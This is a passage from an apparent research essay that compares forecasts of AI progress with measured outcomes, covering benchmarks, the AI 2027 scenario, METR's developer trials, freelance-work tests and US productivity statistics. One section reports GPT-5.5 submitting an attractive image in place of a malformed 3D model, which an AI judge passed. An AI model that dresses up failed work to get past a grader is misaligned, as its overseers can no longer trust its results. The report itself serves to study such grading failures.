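| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
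| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters expected very fast progress on benchmarks and were roughly right. Their forecasts were too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and almost exact on the other two. Some of them were helped by OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the record to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath while the survey was running.

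Their forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three, which fits the economists' complaint that technologists exaggerate the importance of their technology. But they underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that even with the correct one, a typical forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have guessed too low, at about $19 billion.

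Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, also found her forecast for the following year too cautious. In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year, the longest task an AI could complete half the time would take a human 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours. By March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. She called her forecast much too conservative, but noted that the true figure for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. That summer, Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisited her prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She had thought the prediction had clearly failed, but found the evidence more ambiguous.

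People in the industry have also made predictions that were too early, mostly about general ability or widespread use. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers, but it was not true of programmers in general.

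Enthusiasts sometimes overshoot on benchmarks too. One forecast graded in *2025 in AI predictions* was that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts, each for about a year ahead, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate doesn't show much about AI timelines, because the forecasts cover much more than capabilities and a forecaster can raise the rate by making safer predictions.

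*AI 2027* is a more useful case because it made detailed, dated predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors have graded it themselves. They first estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in mid-2026 they put it at 70–90%, depending on the measures they included. Kokotajlo used 75% as his summary figure. At that pace, 12 months of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. They said their biggest error was expecting much more public interest in AI than there had been, and the Chinese government had not consolidated the country's AI projects as the scenario described.

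Readers noticed early that the scenario forecast faster progress than was happening. After GPT-5's release, tdo (2025) wrote in *tdko's Shortform* that the model had a time horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success. One person replied that the scenario's steepest curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. The record was still 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, so that curve was at least four months early. Another person pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 75%, while the scenario's forecast was 85% by the end of August.

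A grade of 75% may be too high or too low, depending on the measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the scenario and extrapolations of METR's chart both overestimate, by a large and growing margin, the length of the research tasks that AI can do inside OpenAI. But METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, points to faster progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it called that figure very uncertain.

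The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this puts reality several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The index behind the estimate also favours tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement. The finding is a good reason to doubt that the scenario's dates were far too early, but it is too uncertain to show that they were too late.

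The generalists' worst misses on benchmarks were much larger than this. Steinhardt's forecasters expected AI to take nearly four years to reach a score on MATH that it reached in one, while the progress that the scenario forecast for 12 months took 13 to 17. MATH is an extreme example, and a fair comparison would need both groups to answer the same questions. So far, though, the people with shorter timelines have been closer on benchmarks, and their worst mistakes have been about what would happen outside benchmarks.

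### From benchmarks to dates

Accurate forecasts of benchmarks don't guarantee accurate forecasts of AGI. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-run risks, including extinction. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The XPT's superforecasters were less accurate on AI than the experts, but the most accurate participants overall did not necessarily share the experts' long-run views.

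The AI Digest survey is a more direct test, because respondents gave their timelines. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, possibly by chance. Someone can expect advanced AI late because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly, or because they think high scores will mean little. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and then had a median of about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree mainly about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI, so no benchmark result could settle their disagreement.

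More forecasting questions would help, especially ones resolved soon enough to be useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months ahead, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. That would produce dozens of results instead of a handful, though forecasts about the same few models would still tend to be right or wrong together.

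The XPT's next questions resolve in 2030. They include the share of US output from software and information services and the share of adults in rich countries in the labour force, so they will begin to test forecasts of AI's impact as well as its capabilities. Both groups thought it unlikely that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, so that question will be informative only if he has.

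## Benchmark scores against results at work

In July 2025, the month AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI had made skilled programmers slower. People at AI companies tended to base their forecasts on contests and benchmarks, while many economists gave more weight to what happened when people used AI in their jobs. Karger and colleagues note that computer scientists build benchmarks to track what AI systems can do, while economists study how the systems spread and what they change. Benchmarks are most of what a forecaster needs to estimate when AGI will arrive, but forecasting a growth rate also requires the economists' evidence.

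### Why a high score may not speed up a job

A benchmark question usually contains everything needed to answer it, and a program can often check the answer in seconds. Customers seldom describe what they want so completely. Much of what a programmer or an accountant knows about a firm isn't written down where an AI system could read it. Somebody also has to check the work before anyone relies on it. A model's training data may also include problems similar to those on the test, in which case the model will do better on the test than on new problems.

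Even a model that is as good as its score implies can only speed up part of a job. Suppose a software feature takes ten hours: two to find out what the customer wants, four to write the code, two to test it and two for a colleague to review it. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the job takes 6.4 hours, and a team can finish 1.56 times as many features. If the reviewer needs an extra hour because no colleague can explain why the code looks as it does, the team finishes only 1.35 times as many. Even if writing the code then took no time, the figure would rise only to 1.43. This is the weak-links argument from growth theory applied to one job.

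Benchmarks can also understate what AI can do. A tester who gives a model a small budget and poor tools will get worse results than a determined user would. Comparing times on a fixed list of tasks also leaves out the work people do with AI that they would otherwise never have started.

### The early trials

The first studies of generative AI at work found large gains. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents, and those with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Inexperienced agents gained the most, and the most skilled gained very little. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and delicate emails, and let half of them use ChatGPT. That half took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher.

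Programming looked even more promising. In a trial reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to build a simple web server as quickly as possible, and those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot took 56% less time. Becker and colleagues doubt that this is much evidence about ordinary work, since few programmers mostly do such small, self-contained tasks, and the model had probably seen many similar servers in training. The customer-support study is stronger evidence because the agents were doing their normal jobs, but those jobs consisted of many short conversations with quick results.

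In a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants, those who used GPT-4 worked faster and better on most of the tasks, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer on one task that the researchers had designed to be beyond the model. Still, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that most studies have found gains of 15–50%. An economist who followed this research in early 2025 had good reason to expect AI to speed up programmers.

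### METR's trial

Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't make them look more productive by leading them to split tasks up or pick easier ones.

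Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models then available. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and paid them more for closer predictions.

| Who predicted or measured it | Minutes with AI, for a task that takes 100 without |
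|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The uncertainty around the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been small. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the savings that both groups of experts forecast. The economists, mostly academics and doctoral students at leading universities, expected too much from AI, which counts against the idea that economists are always conservative about it. Their forecast was one percentage point away from the machine-learning experts', and the two groups' capability forecasts in the FRI economists' survey were similarly close.

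The economists may have relied on published trials. Becker and colleagues cite two controlled trials of coding speed that found time savings of 21% and 56%, with a midpoint of 38.5%. If the economists started from these trials, they followed good forecasting practice by using similar cases, but the trials involved simpler tasks and less experienced people. Economists can also expect large savings on single tasks and still accept the weak-links argument for modest growth.

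The developers were free not to use AI, so it could hardly have slowed them down if they had known when it would help. They evidently overestimated it, even after dozens of hours of use. Some may also have accepted slower work because it took less effort. Screen recordings showed them writing less code and spending more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and said it lacked information about their projects' unwritten conventions. It slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.

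Becker and colleagues also found that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution to these tasks, an early sign that developers might soon benefit. But the agents left out tests, documentation or required formatting. An automatic grader that only ran the code would have passed some of the work that the projects' maintainers would have sent back. The researchers warned against applying the slowdown to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

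### Repeating it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers had taken 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect. The intervals for the original trial and for the returning developers overlap only at slowdowns of 2% to 9%, so AI's effect on those developers had probably changed.

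METR thinks AI saves developers more time than it measured. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It calls the new data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the gain and is now considering other study designs.

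The best-known field evidence against AI's usefulness, a trial of software developers, was accurate about early 2025 but probably out of date within a year. The newer evidence is poor, largely because programmers had come to depend on the tools. That dependence is some evidence that the tools help, but the developers in the first trial also liked tools that slowed them down.

### More code than software

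Company records avoid the problem of refusals because they include people who would never join a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records for 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within twelve months. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting.

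The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in ten months. It is less certain how much of this increase AI caused. The researchers compared each developer before and after adopting AI with developers whose use hadn't changed in the same months, and their preferred estimate is a gain of 46%. Stricter methods gave estimates of 14–18%, which were only weakly distinguishable from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

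The gain was about 44% in code the company had started since 2022 and 12%, not statistically significant, in older code. That fits METR's first trial, in which the projects were ten years old on average. Adopting AI raised output by only about 12% at first, and this gain doubled after around nine months of use.

Colleagues couldn't review all this code as carefully as before. The load on each reviewer doubled, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews made up for the drop in human reviews. Developers had to undo more changes than before, but that number grew more slowly than their output. That is reassuring, though problems such as hard-to-maintain code may take years to show up. Monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April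 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7.

AI reviewers may not remove the bottleneck. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a November 2026 study, did not support the hypothesis that developers who used AI for reviewing had less trouble with the volume of code. The comparison can't show cause, since overloaded reviewers may be more likely to use AI.

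Demirer and colleagues tracked code further along its path to users. They combined public activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, with records of AI use for over 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group was less likely to be using AI too. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

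| What they counted | Output after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every step that needs more human work. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. The number of new apps in four large app stores grew, but total use of new apps did not. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, which may have benefited more.

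Under the bottleneck formula from growth theory, this could change as firms reorganise. Suppose code-writing accounts for half the value of software work. With an elasticity of 0.25, unlimited code raises output by 26% if everything else stays the same, but by 152% if all the programmers can move to the other half of the work. These figures are only illustrative because Demirer and colleagues' model has more stages, but a small gain in releases soon after adoption doesn't imply that the gain will stay small.

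Estimates based on lines of code are the least reliable guide to final output. In July the METR researcher Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He used Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24, and assumed that each line was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. A doubling is plausible at a company that uses its own tools heavily, but developers on GitHub wrote 17 times as many lines and published only 30% more releases.

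### Tests on paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, is meant to combine the realism of field studies with a benchmark's ability to test a model on the day it appears. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote its tasks based on their own work. Other professionals compare an AI's work with a human's without knowing which is which. When GDPval launched, they judged the best model's work at least as good as the human's 48% of the time. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 71% for its own GPT-5.2.

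*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave a very different result that autumn. It tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including animations, floor plans, jewellery designs and data analyses. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers kept 230 of the projects private to reduce the chance that models would train on the answers. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240.

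Both tests use paid professional work and human judges, so the gap between 48% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index shows how much the choice of tasks matters. GDPval has more of the writing and office work that language models do well, while the index has more design, video and 3D modelling, and asks for whole projects. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, poor quality (46% of failures) and incomplete work (36%) were the most common reasons for rejection.

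The low score didn't last.

| Date | Best model | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article. According to the article, the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, says the score is doubling every three months and AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. At that rate the score would pass 100% in March 2027, so the doubling has to stop within months. The second-best model scored 21.3%, so the record depends on one system.

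The rise came from changes in the test conditions as well as better models. The testers originally allowed each agent to spend up to $30 a project. By July they allowed $150 for Fable 5, gave it up to 24 hours and professional software, and added another AI agent to criticise its work. That is closer to how a serious user would work, but it makes the two scores harder to compare. A client who spent $150 on a $200 project would save only $50 before paying someone to check the work.

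The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also shows how automatic grading can go wrong. The organisation's AI judge matched human verdicts on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A grader would notice only by opening the model in the right software. The AI judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so automatic grades can show which model is better without showing how close it is to doing the job.

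The same report found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer. This conflicts with forecasts based on METR's time horizons, which assume that long tasks are harder for AI. The assumption works for software, but AI can finish some long design jobs in minutes and fail at short tasks such as transcribing the music in a recording.

Another test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, covers 122 professional tasks with checkable results. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them but scores 77.4% on average, so it seems to complete most of the work on many tasks that it fails. An employer would still need someone to finish those tasks.

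None of these tests shows that AI can replace a freelancer. The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, and the freelancers who supplied the projects also supplied the instructions and files needed to do them. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but think the tasks are too well defined for high scores to mean that AI can do a whole profession.

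### What would change forecasters' minds

Economists who cited the 2.5% or METR's 19% slowdown as a limit on AI were treating a dated measurement as a lasting one. At the company with the doubling target, developers took about nine months to get the full benefit, and three new frontier models came out in that time. A field study that waits for people to learn a tool will therefore describe old models and usually understate what the newest can do. It helps to date a result by the tool's release rather than the year of publication.

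Insiders made the opposite mistake by using benchmark scores to predict what would soon happen in offices. A forecaster in October 2025 who knew only that AI had won gold at the olympiad would probably have guessed that it could complete far more than six of the 240 projects.

A small survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, run soon after GPT-5's release in August 2025, asked forecasters which results would change their minds. It also asked them to estimate the chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among eight experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 8% among ten superforecasters.

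Neither group would have changed its estimate much if AI had beaten people on RE-Bench, a benchmark of day-long machine-learning tasks, because many already expected that by 2027. One participant compared it to "teaching to the test", which can raise scores without giving pupils broader skills. But if AI had done better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' estimate would have risen to 18% and the experts' would have stayed almost the same, at 20.5%, removing nearly all of that disagreement.

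Even a realistic test of AI's abilities would not have removed the disagreement about AI's consequences. The survey also asked about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed that AI progress had sped up tenfold, but they remained far apart. These figures are rough, because the survey had 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Still, they suggest that such a test would do much more to reduce disagreement about AI's abilities than about its consequences.

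## Productivity forecasts against measured productivity

National statistics are the main test of forecasts of AI's economic effects, although they are published slowly and reflect much more than AI. Economists have made such forecasts since 2023, and the highest well-known forecast is about twenty times the lowest.

Daron Acemoglu's forecast of AI's effect on productivity is the lowest of those discussed here. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania research group that usually estimates the effects of tax and spending plans, published a slightly higher one in 2025. Francesco Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, made estimates in 2024 and 2025, and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made theirs in 2024. Karger and colleagues summarise all of these. Goldman Sachs and McKinsey made their forecasts in 2023, a few months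 after ChatGPT's release.

| Forecast | What it measures | Period | Points added to growth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | TFP | Ten years | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | Level of productivity and GDP (+1.5% by 2035) | Ten years | about 0.15 |
| McKinsey, 2023 | Labour productivity | To 2040 | 0.1–0.6 |
| OECD authors, 2024 | TFP | Ten years | 0.25–0.6 |
| OECD authors, 2025 | Labour productivity in the countries most exposed to AI | Ten years | 0.4–1.3 |
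| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | TFP | Ten years | 0.5–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US labour productivity | Ten years after wide adoption | about 1.5 |

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so it also rises when workers get more equipment. TFP excludes that effect. Higher TFP leads firms to buy more equipment, and in a standard growth model where labour earns 60% of income, each point of TFP eventually adds about 1.7 points to output per hour. This converts the OECD authors' 2024 range to 0.4–1.0 points, close to their 2025 range. Penn Wharton expects the total gain to reach only 3.7% by 2075, so most of the boost to annual growth comes early. Aghion and Bunel also expect their gains to be temporary unless AI automates the production of ideas.

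### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu's 0.7% is the product of four numbers: the share of tasks that AI can help with (19.9%), the share of those that firms will find profitable to automate within ten years (23%), labour's share of their cost (57%) and the labour cost saved (27%). Multiplying a task's share of output by its cost saving relies on Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. The theorem is accurate for small changes because they don't shift much spending from one task to another.

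The often-quoted productivity gain of 0.07 points a year comes from the April 2024 draft of Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. The draft's abstract gives a gain of at most 0.71% over ten years (quoted in Marginal Revolution, 2024). In the journal version, Acemoglu (2025) multiplies 4.6% of tasks by an average cost saving of 14.4% and gets 0.66%. He then lowers this to about 0.5% because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, and he expects AI to help less with work that depends on context and has no clear measure of success to learn from.

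Only one of the four inputs, the 19.9%, describes GPT-4. It comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of which tasks such a model could speed up. The 27% is the average of a 14% gain in the customer-support study, whose assistant used GPT-3, and a 40% gain in the writing experiment, which used the first ChatGPT. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, rather than language models. The 57% is wages' share of costs, which is unrelated to AI.

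Two later experiments updated the 27%. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) used results from translators to estimate that the largest models then available would have raised the gains in the two studies to 25.5% and 54.9%, an average of 40.2%. A follow-up with consultants, data analysts and managers, also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), projected that AI would raise productivity on affected tasks by an average of 175.1% over the decade. Multiplying this figure by 19.9% and 57% gives a gain of 20%, almost thirty times Acemoglu's estimate.

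That calculation leaves out the 23%, so it treats every task that AI can help with as worth automating. It also uses a productivity gain in place of the cost saving in Acemoglu's formula. The two are nearly equal when they are small, but someone who produces 175% more an hour needs only 64% fewer hours for the same work, and no saving can exceed 100%. The table uses the cost saving and varies the share of tasks that firms automate.

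| Inputs | Labour saved on each task | Share of suitable tasks automated | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's draft | 27% | 23% | 0.7% |
| Largest models of 2024 | 40% | 23% | 1.0% |
| Models projected in 2025 | 64% | 23% | 1.7% |
| Same models, half of tasks | 64% | 50% | 3.6% |
| Same models, all tasks | 64% | 100% | 7.2% |

Better models alone raise the estimate from 0.07 to about 0.17 points a year. Reaching the OECD range also requires firms to automate far more of the tasks that AI suits, which depends on AI's price and firms' willingness to reorganise. If AI could help with twice as many tasks, every figure in the last column would double. The formula becomes less accurate as the changes get bigger. For the last row, the bottleneck formula from growth theory gives 9.7% with an elasticity of 0.5, because it accounts for workers freed by AI moving to other tasks.

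Acemoglu's model also leaves out some of AI's possible effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the four ways he thinks AI could raise productivity. His estimate includes automation and help for human workers, but excludes cheaper versions of tasks that machines already do and entirely new tasks. New tasks offset automation in his own account of the twentieth century, so leaving them out is a serious omission, though he argues that some of them, such as manipulative advertising, would raise GDP while making people worse off.

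He doesn't present the estimate as a limit on what AI could ever do. Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports that he answered a panel question about the next ten years with "Huge uncertainty". He added that future capabilities could be much better, but that it would take time to perfect the applications and get complex organisations to adopt them.

### US productivity since 2019

The official US productivity figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) and cover private business outside farming. FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database, has annual labour productivity in its *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series and total factor productivity in a second series.

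| Annual growth | 2007–19 average | 2019–25 average | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% | −1.6% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| TFP | 0.6% | 1.0% | 3.9% | −1.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

From 2023 to 2025, the first three years after ChatGPT's release, labour productivity grew by 2.5% a year, one percentage point above its 2007–19 average. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.3% a year, 0.7 points above its average for the same period. If AI had caused all the extra TFP growth, its effect would have been ten times what Acemoglu forecast and well inside Aghion and Bunel's range. But TFP also grew by 1.3% a year from 2000 to 2007, before generative AI, and growth in 2007–19 was unusually weak. TFP growth in 2023–25 was only 0.4 points above its average since 1987, which is 0.9%.

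The timing doesn't fit a large AI effect very well either. TFP growth fell by almost half in 2025, while AI was spreading quickly. Labour productivity growth slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish news report. It was 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

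News reports gave more prominence to a higher figure. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) uses the annualised rate for a single quarter, in which productivity rose by about 0.9%. Annualised quarterly rates vary widely. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US Productivity Rebounds* (2026) reported a rate of 4.9% for the same quarter a year earlier, when growth over the whole year was 1.9%.

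### AI's share of the growth

Usage gives a rough estimate of AI's contribution to productivity. Korinek and colleagues estimated that AI did about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. If it saved 27% of the labour on that work, Acemoglu's formula gives a total TFP gain of 0.2%, roughly what he would have expected by now.

Workers' reports suggest a larger gain. In the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the time that people said AI saved them in late 2024 came to 1.4% of all working hours. If they had turned all of it into extra output, TFP would already have been about 0.8% higher, more than Acemoglu forecast for the whole decade. The actual gain was probably smaller, because people can spend saved time on other things and may overestimate how much they save, as METR's programmers badly did. TFP grew by about 4% from 2023 to 2025, so on these two estimates AI accounts for between a twentieth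 and a fifth of that growth.

The TFP figures are too volatile to show an effect that small. Much of the variation comes from the business cycle. A restaurant that keeps its ten cooks through a quiet month serves fewer meals per hour worked, and its productivity jumps when customers return, although nobody cooks any differently. Suppose TFP growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of one percentage point, which is a low estimate, since it was 1.8 points between 2021 and 2025. An effect can be detected when it is about twice the standard error of the average. An effect of 0.07 points a year would take about 800 years of data to detect, one of 0.6 points about 11 years, and one of 1.5 points about two. Even these estimates assume that we know how fast TFP would have grown without AI.

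Productivity figures also change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put labour productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%. Less than three weeks later, the estimate was 1.8%, according to Floor Daily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the next quarter's figure was cut from 0.8% to 0.3%. The figure for the quarter after that rose from 1.4% in the BLS's August release to 2.1% in November. For 2024, the BLS (2025) raised TFP growth in private business from 1.3% to 1.5%, a revision about three times the size of the yearly effect Acemoglu forecast for AI.

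The latest productivity figure will probably change as well. Three weeks after that figure came out, the Commerce Department raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3% (RTTNews, *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3*, 2026). If hours worked stay the same and the whole revision is in the business sector, which produces about three-quarters of GDP, productivity growth over the year would rise from 2.1% to about 2.4%.

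Statisticians have trouble measuring both output and hours. GDP measures spending and gross domestic income measures earnings, and the two should be equal. In the third quarter of 2025, US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% and income at 2.4%, according to NDTV Profit's *US GDP Grows 4.3% In Third Quarter, Fastest In Two Years* (2025). The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) warns that the data may leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working, which would undercount hours and overstate productivity. In Britain, a new way of counting hours and workers raised estimated average productivity growth for 1997 to 2024 from 1.1% to 1.3%, according to News Anyway's *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026).

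### The investment boom

AI can raise GDP without making anyone more productive, because building data centres counts towards GDP. Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre, $60 of it on imported chips and $40 on American construction and equipment. Statisticians subtract imports, so US GDP rises by $40, even if the company never uses the data centre.

Once a data centre opens, it adds to the country's stock of capital. Output per hour then rises because each worker has more capital to work with, which economists call capital deepening. In 2025, capital per hour worked rose by 2.3%. Capital earns roughly 40% of income, so this contributed 0.9 points to that year's 2.2% growth in labour productivity. Total factor productivity (TFP) contributed 0.8 points and a more skilled and experienced workforce 0.4. The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't separate out AI's part in any of these contributions.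 It describes TFP as the joint result of new technology, efficiency, economies of scale and other factors.

Most of the AI boom is too recent to appear in the detailed capital data, which end in 2024. In that year information-processing equipment added 0.3 points to capital growth, and its contribution had fallen for two years in a row. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and expected to spend about twice that in 2026. If this equipment earns little at first, it will lower measured TFP, because inputs will rise faster than output. That would add to the understatement of early gains that the J-curve theory predicts.

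### Jobs and firms

If firms were replacing workers with AI, they would produce as much as before in fewer hours. Total US hours rose by only 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output rose by 2.3%. Labour's share of output also fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Automation could explain both, but lower immigration also holds hours down, and labour's share began falling long before ChatGPT.

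Studies of particular groups of workers are more informative. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Older workers in the same jobs were largely unaffected, and pay in those jobs rose. Karger and colleagues think this is consistent with firms employing fewer but more experienced people. By August 2026, Brynjolfsson's team put the gap at 19%, in an update whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

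Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it wasn't clearly larger at employers that had adopted AI. One would expect a decline caused by AI to occur mainly at those employers, so something else, such as weak demand, may be responsible. In the United States, Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable. Davis found that employment in the most exposed industries had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen.

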